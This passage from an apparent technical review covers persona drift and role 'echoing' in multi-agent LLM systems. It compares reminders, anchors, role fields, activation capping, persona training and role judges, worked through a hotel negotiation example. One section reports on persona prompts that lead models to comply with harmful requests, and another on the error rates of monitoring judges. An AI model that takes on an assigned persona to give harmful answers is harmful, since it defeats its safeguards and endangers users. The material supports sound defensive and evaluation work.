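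The effect of a reminder also wore off quickly. When the full prompt was repeated on a fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points across intervals with a reminder and fell by 5.2 across intervals without one, although the steep early fall exaggerates the difference. Giving five reminders instead of three hardly changed the total decline. A reminder therefore seems to raise the score briefly without stopping the drift.

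The large effect of specific corrections may not mean that the student became more convincing overall. The model that wrote the corrections knew which symptoms had lost points, and the judges then scored the same symptoms, so the student may have improved only on the symptoms in the questionnaire. The corrections also used the student's own first score as their target, so they would preserve a portrayal that was wrong from the start.

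Specific corrections also require many extra model calls. Seven rounds of rating by four judges add 28 calls to a conversation of 28 messages. A single judge might be enough, since one judge's ratings had a reliability of 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.97 for the average of four.

The students had to maintain a certain manner, and they had no prompting in the conversation to take over the friend's role. The results therefore don't show how well any of these reminders would stop an agent playing a customer from acting as a hotel clerk.

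### What the reminder should contain

Ding and colleagues tried to restore the usual assistant manner of models that had lost it during long coding sessions. Their remedy, which they call an anchor, adds a short scripted exchange of about 78 tokens:

1. A user message reminds the model that it is an AI assistant and has no aesthetic preferences.
2. A scripted reply says, "Understood."
3. A second user message asks for a one-line computer command without any introduction.
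4. A scripted reply gives the command.

They compared the anchor with several alternatives on Claude Sonnet 5, using their 0-to-3 scale, where higher means more like a typical assistant.

| Inserted text | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Exchanges of the same form about note headings, unit conversions or numbered lists | 1.90 to 2.16 |
| Anchor | 2.91 |
| The anchor's instructions, stated before the session and again before the question | 2.99 |

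The unrelated exchanges produced between 26% and 45% of the anchor's improvement, so some of the anchor's effect came from interrupting the session with any short, structured task. Plain repetition worked slightly better than the anchor but used about 160 tokens, and its second copy always came right before the question. The anchor still worked about 100 messages after the program inserted it, while the effect of restating the coding session's goal faded.

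A high score here mostly measures obedience to the anchor, because the anchor states that the model has no aesthetic preferences and the test then asks for its favourite programming language. The anchor also raised the scores of models that had barely drifted, so Ding and colleagues describe it as a general reset.

Its two parts, the identity reminder and the example, fixed different problems. The reminder alone restored the assistant's manner, but only about 30% of replies followed the format for commands. With the example alone, about 95% followed the format, but the manner didn't recover. This fits the results for the simulated students, where a correction that named the missing behaviour worked best.

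The anchor would not suit a model playing a hotel customer, because it tells the model to be an assistant. A customer version could tell the model to seek a room for itself and include an example in which it questions a price. Nobody appears to have tested such a version.

### Where the reminder should go

Shekkizhar and colleagues tried reminding their negotiating agents of their roles every few turns, and the conversations became disordered. One agent, which had already begun speaking as the hotel, copied its reminder into a message and did not return to its own role.

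The paper doesn't give an echoing rate for this method, so its harm is hard to compare with the benefit of other reminders. The main fault seems to be placing the reminder inside the agent's own last message. In the student study, the reminder was a separate message labeled "user" that began with "System:" and disappeared after one reply, so nothing marked it as the student's own writing. The wording also differed, since the negotiator's reminder might be only "You are a customer agent", which is less informative than a full description. Testing both placements with the same text would show which difference mattered.

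### Stating the role before each message

A program can also make the agent produce the reminder itself. Shekkizhar and colleagues tested a structured format in which every reply has two fields. The agent first fills in `role`, a short description of its identity, and then `message`, the text for its partner. The program sends the partner only the message.

The agent writes its role description again before each message. Because a language model writes from left to right, the description is among the last things it has processed when it starts the message. The description therefore cannot become outdated or end up far back in the history.

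With this format, echoing fell to 9% across 24 pairings of GPT and Claude Sonnet models in the three sales domains. This figure should not be compared with the study's highest rate of 70%, because Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rates and this test did not include the Gemini models. The researchers left them out because those models failed to combine tools with structured output.

The right baseline is the same models' ordinary echoing rate. GPT-4o's rates in the three domains average 33%, and Claude Sonnet 4's rates differed so much that its highest must have been at least 43%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, however, already echoed in at most 13% of conversations. The format must therefore have helped some models considerably, while GPT-5 had little room to improve. The average reduction depends on how many pairings each model contributed.

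The test also lacked a control like the unrelated exchanges Ding and colleagues used. As a control, an agent could fill in a field for the date or the current offer before each message. If echoing fell as much as it did with the role description, the role description would not be the cause.

The declaration adds perhaps only a dozen tokens to each reply, provided the model supports the format. A message can still be wrong when its declaration is correct, as o3's supply-chain proposal showed.

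### Capping a model's activations

A developer with access to a model's weights can intervene more directly. Lu and colleagues developed activation capping to stop a model from moving too far away from its default assistant character. At selected layers, it changes the model's activations *h* as follows:

$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min\big(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0\big)$$

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ measures how far the activations lie toward its assistant end, and τ is the lowest value allowed. Suppose *v* has length 1 and τ is 5. If ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is 3, the minimum is −2, and the formula adds 2*v*, which raises the value to 5. If ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

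Lu and colleagues applied the cap to 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They set τ at the 25th percentile of measurements from a large set of responses, some in the default character and some in other roles.

They then tested prompts that assign a persona likely to go along with harmful requests. Without the cap, these prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. The cap reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Many of the prompts would still have produced harmful answers. Users of closed models also can't apply the method.

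The cap could help an agent whose role resembles an assistant's, such as a reviewer or tutor, but it might weaken the role-play of a customer or an opponent. When Lu and colleagues pushed models away from the assistant end, the models took on assigned roles more fully, so holding them near that end should make this harder. A capped customer might therefore adopt the clerk's helpful manner sooner.

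This is an inference, because Lu and colleagues did not test customer or negotiator roles. There is also some evidence against it. With the cap in place, Qwen was still willing to play a broker who deals in inside information, though it steered the user toward legal alternatives. The role of an ordinary hotel guest contains nothing harmful to suppress, so the cap might leave it unchanged. An easy first test would be to check whether the model's activations fall below τ when it plays a customer.

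Models playing adversarial roles can fail in two opposite ways. When Ghate and colleagues had models play a menacing character in a game, open-weight models carried on after the player had signalled discomfort, while Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped the character. A cap that holds a model closer to its assistant character might reduce the first problem but make the second worse.

A cap for a negotiator might work better along a different direction, found by subtracting a model's average activations as a clerk from its average activations as a guest. The developer could then keep the customer agent's activations toward the guest end. Jeong and colleagues measured a role vector in Qwen 3.5 9B, which suggests such a direction exists, but their result doesn't show that moving a model along it would prevent echoing. In one test by Ding and colleagues, steering a model along an axis failed to restore its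 assistant manner.

### Training a model to keep its persona

Training could make a persona more stable without reminders. Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses, a scoring method rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Their scores measured consistency with the persona across several turns, so the model could learn from slips that happen only in longer conversations. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* reports that this training reduced inconsistency by more than 55%.

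That figure is a relative reduction, so the remaining inconsistency depends on how much there was to begin with. It also comes from the same measures the model was trained to improve, and a model can raise a consistency score by repeating facts from its description. Ratings from people who had not seen those measures would be a stronger test.

Other work suggests that training models to simulate people works better than prompting them to do so. In *Simulated students in tutoring dialogues*, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) compared simulated students with real tutoring dialogues. Prompted models did poorly, and models trained on examples or preferences did better but were still limited. Naous and colleagues' results with user models suggest the same.

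Training requires access to the model's weights, suitable conversations and a lot of computation. A model trained to stay in role as a patient may be no better at staying in role as a car buyer. Most developers will need fewer resources if they choose an existing model that already keeps its role.

### Different models, private tools and shorter exchanges

In the negotiations, the choice of model for the customer affected echoing more than any prompt did. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with GPT-5 would reduce echoing far more than adding the study's anti-echoing instructions.

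The case for testing models in the role is stronger than the case for using two different ones. Most of the 66 pairings in the Salesforce study combined different models, and echoing was still common. Luo and Laban found less echoing in mixed pairs than in self-play, but with only three models. Different models also change each other's style and habits in new ways, so mixing them doesn't guarantee distinct voices. The developer also has to maintain prompts and formats for both models.

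Giving each agent private tools and goals did not prevent echoing either, even though, as Shekkizhar and colleagues point out, an agent's tools indicate its role. Their study did not test shared tools, so keeping tools separate may have reduced echoing somewhat. The clearer benefit of separate tools is that they limit what a confused agent can do. For example, a customer agent that starts talking like a clerk still can't change the hotel's records.

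Shorter conversations might help, because echoing tended to begin late in a negotiation. But ordinary negotiations in the study lasted 8.7 turns on average, so a limit of six would have cut off many good deals as well as bad ones. If confirming a deal triggers the echoing, a shorter negotiation would only make the echoing start sooner. The simulated students also lost much of their manner within eight messages. An experiment would have to assign length limits at random to find out whether brevity itself protects a role.

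Agents could also exchange documents instead of chatting. The hotel's booking tool already takes a room number, a number of nights, a price and a list of extras. If each offer consisted of those fields, the customer agent would have no welcoming phrases to copy, and the program could reject an offer that came from the wrong agent. Neither agent would need to read twenty earlier messages to find the current price.

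No study of echoing seems to have tried this, and related evidence is mixed. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites work by Robinette and colleagues (2026) that tested summaries, repeated instructions and a change to the model's attention in long conversations, and improved compliance by up to 79%. But when coding tools replaced a long history with a summary, the models' manner did not reliably return to normal. A prose summary can carry over the old manner more easily than a table of offers. Documents also leave out information that an open conversation would bring out, such as why a guest needs a late checkout.

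### Monitoring the role and the result

Some agents will lose their roles whatever the developer does, so a system needs a way to detect this. One way is to add a persona probe, which is a question about the agent's role, to a copy of the conversation. For the customer agent, the probe could be "Who is paying for this room?" A correct answer is only weak evidence that the agent is keeping to its role, because it may still act out of role when it isn't asked about it.

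A role judge evaluates what the agent wrote. Ghate and colleagues had a judge score every reply on each of four principles, as a clear breach, a partial violation or full adherence. One principle for a tutor was to leave the final answer to the student. The simulated user never saw the scores, so they couldn't influence its behavior. Scoring each reply gives a developer more information than a single verdict on the whole conversation, but it requires one extra model call per reply.

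Judges make mistakes, and their error rates depend on what they read. The Salesforce study reports that GPT-4o found 95% of the echoing, based on the human check that confirmed 39 of 45 flagged conversations and found echoing in 2 of 45 cleared ones. But half of that sample consisted of flagged conversations, which are much rarer in practice. If a judge flags a share *f* of all conversations, the estimated true rate is

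$$\frac{39}{45}f+\frac{2}{45}(1-f)$$

With *f* = 28%, the judge would find about 88% of the echoing. With *f* = 9%, as in the structured format, the true rate would be about 12%, because misses outnumber false alarms. This assumes the judge makes the same errors in every setting, which is uncertain. In car sales, for example, one in five of its flags was wrong, compared with one in fifteen in supply-chain deals.

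Scores for manner are even less certain. When Ding and colleagues compared judges, the judges' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.42 (1 is perfect), but their scores had a correlation of 0.75. Such judges are more useful for comparing two prompts than for setting a fixed limit on drift.

A small manual check can also be falsely reassuring. According to Shekkizhar and colleagues, CRMArena-Pro, a test for business agents, reported a 5% error rate for its simulated users based on a reading of 20 conversations. One error in 20 conversations is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 25%.

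Probes and judges don't show whether the agent got a good deal. Three of the hotel conversations that Shekkizhar and colleagues print illustrate this. The scores below assume that each customer had the printed instructions, which set a limit of $150.

| Customer's model | Deal | Did it keep its role? | Customer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $140 with Wi-Fi, breakfast and late checkout | No, it spoke as the hotel after the booking | 21 |
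| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $160 with Wi-Fi and late checkout | No | −2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $175 with Wi-Fi and breakfast | Yes | −17 |

The study's example of an agent that stays in role is Claude Sonnet 4, which bargains like a guest throughout. It says that $170 is "pushing my budget" and then accepts $175, the worst deal of the three. A judge that checks only whether agents stay in role would approve this deal and flag the best one, while a judge that checks only for completion would approve all three. Developers therefore need to record whether the agent stayed in role separately from the value of the result.

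### The hotel pair with these measures

The simplest way to protect the hotel customer is a check in ordinary code. In the printed setup, the hotel agent can make a booking as soon as it judges that the customer has agreed. The developer could require the customer's program to approve each booking first, and it would approve only a king room with Wi-Fi for $150 or less. This check would have stopped the bookings at $160 and $175, whatever the customer had said.

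Next, the developer could run several candidate models as the customer and choose one that bargains well and rarely echoes. The prompt should describe a guest who wants a room and leave out the commission and "flexibility in pricing", which suit a clerk. In some of the test conversations, the hotel agent should directly ask for the guest's budget. Ghate and colleagues found that failures clustered where a role required a model to withhold something the user wanted, as a guest hiding a budget must do.

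During the negotiation, a judge could read each message before the hotel receives it. If the customer writes, "I've saved that offer for you," the program discards the message and asks for another, with a correction such as "You are the guest. Decide whether $160 is worth paying." The discarded message isn't added to either agent's history, so neither can build on it. After several failed attempts, the program should stop and ask a person.

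The table compares these measures with others the developer might consider. The effects come from different models, tasks and scales, so they can't be ranked by size or added together.

| Measure | Use for the hotel customer | Measured effect | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | Test candidates as guests | Echoing of 2–10% for GPT-5 and 64–73% for Gemini 2.5 Flash | New tests for every new model |
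| Correct labels | Build a separate history for each agent | No echoing found by human readers in SPASM | Smaller effect on persona drift |
| Role field | State "guest seeking a room" before each message | Echoing of 9% for GPT and Sonnet models | A correct label can precede a wrong message |
| Full prompt repeated | Resend the guest's instructions for one reply | Manner declined 35–38% more slowly | Wears off, and untested on role swaps |
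| Specific correction | Name the clerk's behaviour and ask for the guest's | Manner declined 87% more slowly | Extra model calls, and untested on role swaps |
| Activation capping | Probably avoid | Nearly 60% fewer harmful answers | Needs the weights and may favour the clerk's manner |
| Persona training | Train a model to play guests | Inconsistency down by over 55% | Needs weights, data and computation |
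| Approval in code | Block deals outside the limits | Not measured | Doesn't detect a lost role |

It makes sense to start with the approval check, the labels, the prompt and the role field, which add almost no overhead, and to add a judge if the customer still slips out of its role in logged conversations. The developer should test the measures one at a time, because a correction that helps one model may disrupt another, and agents that echo each other less may bargain worse.

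### When separate roles are worth having

Developers don't need to keep roles and voices distinct if one agent or a short program can do the job. To find out, they have to compare the simpler design with the team, giving both the same model, information and amount of computation. Equal computation matters because a team that makes ten model calls will often beat an agent that makes one, whatever roles its members have.

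Comparisons that come closer to this standard give little evidence that assigned roles help with questions that have known answers. Hao and colleagues found that agents were no more accurate after a full discussion than after each had reconsidered alone, and Yao and colleagues found that assigned personas made little difference. The best counterexample is from Liang and colleagues, who found that debate beat a vote among independent answers on arithmetic puzzles. But those puzzles had tempting wrong answers, and the model was GPT-3.5. Assigning agents to opposing sides may therefore help where a model tends to settle on the same mistake, but this needs testing again with current models.

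The reminder study compared a monitoring agent with plain code. When the judges' scores determined only the timing of a reminder, they worked no better than a fixed schedule, which needs no model. The result was much better when another model used the scores to write a specific correction, so the extra agent was worthwhile when it added information that a timer could not.

Ghate and colleagues provide a similar comparison for planning tests. Their program keeps a grid of user behaviours and role principles, and a planning model writes scenarios for the cells that earlier conversations have missed. With the grid, the conversations covered at least 89% of the 64 cells for every model and role. Without it, the planner had only the role's instructions and covered 39% to 69% with the same number of conversations. Measuring coverage of the grid favours a method that can see the grid, but the version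 without it also found fewer kinds of violations, so tracking which cells had been covered helped the planner more than asking it to think of difficult users.

In the hotel negotiation, code could replace most of the customer's judgement. Under the customer's scoring rule, late checkout is worth exactly $3, so a program applying the rule would never have paid $20 for it. If the hotel published its rooms and prices as data, the program could score every combination and choose the best without a conversation that could go wrong.

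Separate agents make more sense when the parties have private information and opposing interests. A single agent that knew both the most the guest would pay and the lowest price the hotel would accept would find it hard to bargain for each side without using what it knew about the other. A neutral program could calculate a fair price from the two numbers, but only if both sides reported them truthfully. Language models are also useful when the hotel writes in ordinary prose, or when the guest's wishes don't fit a form.

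Simulated customers, patients and students need roles for a different reason, because the conversation itself is the product. A developer testing how a support bot treats an angry traveller can't replace the traveller with a calculation. In these systems, losing the role spoils the result even if every message is polite and every task succeeds, so the expense of a trained user model or a judge for each message is easier to justify.
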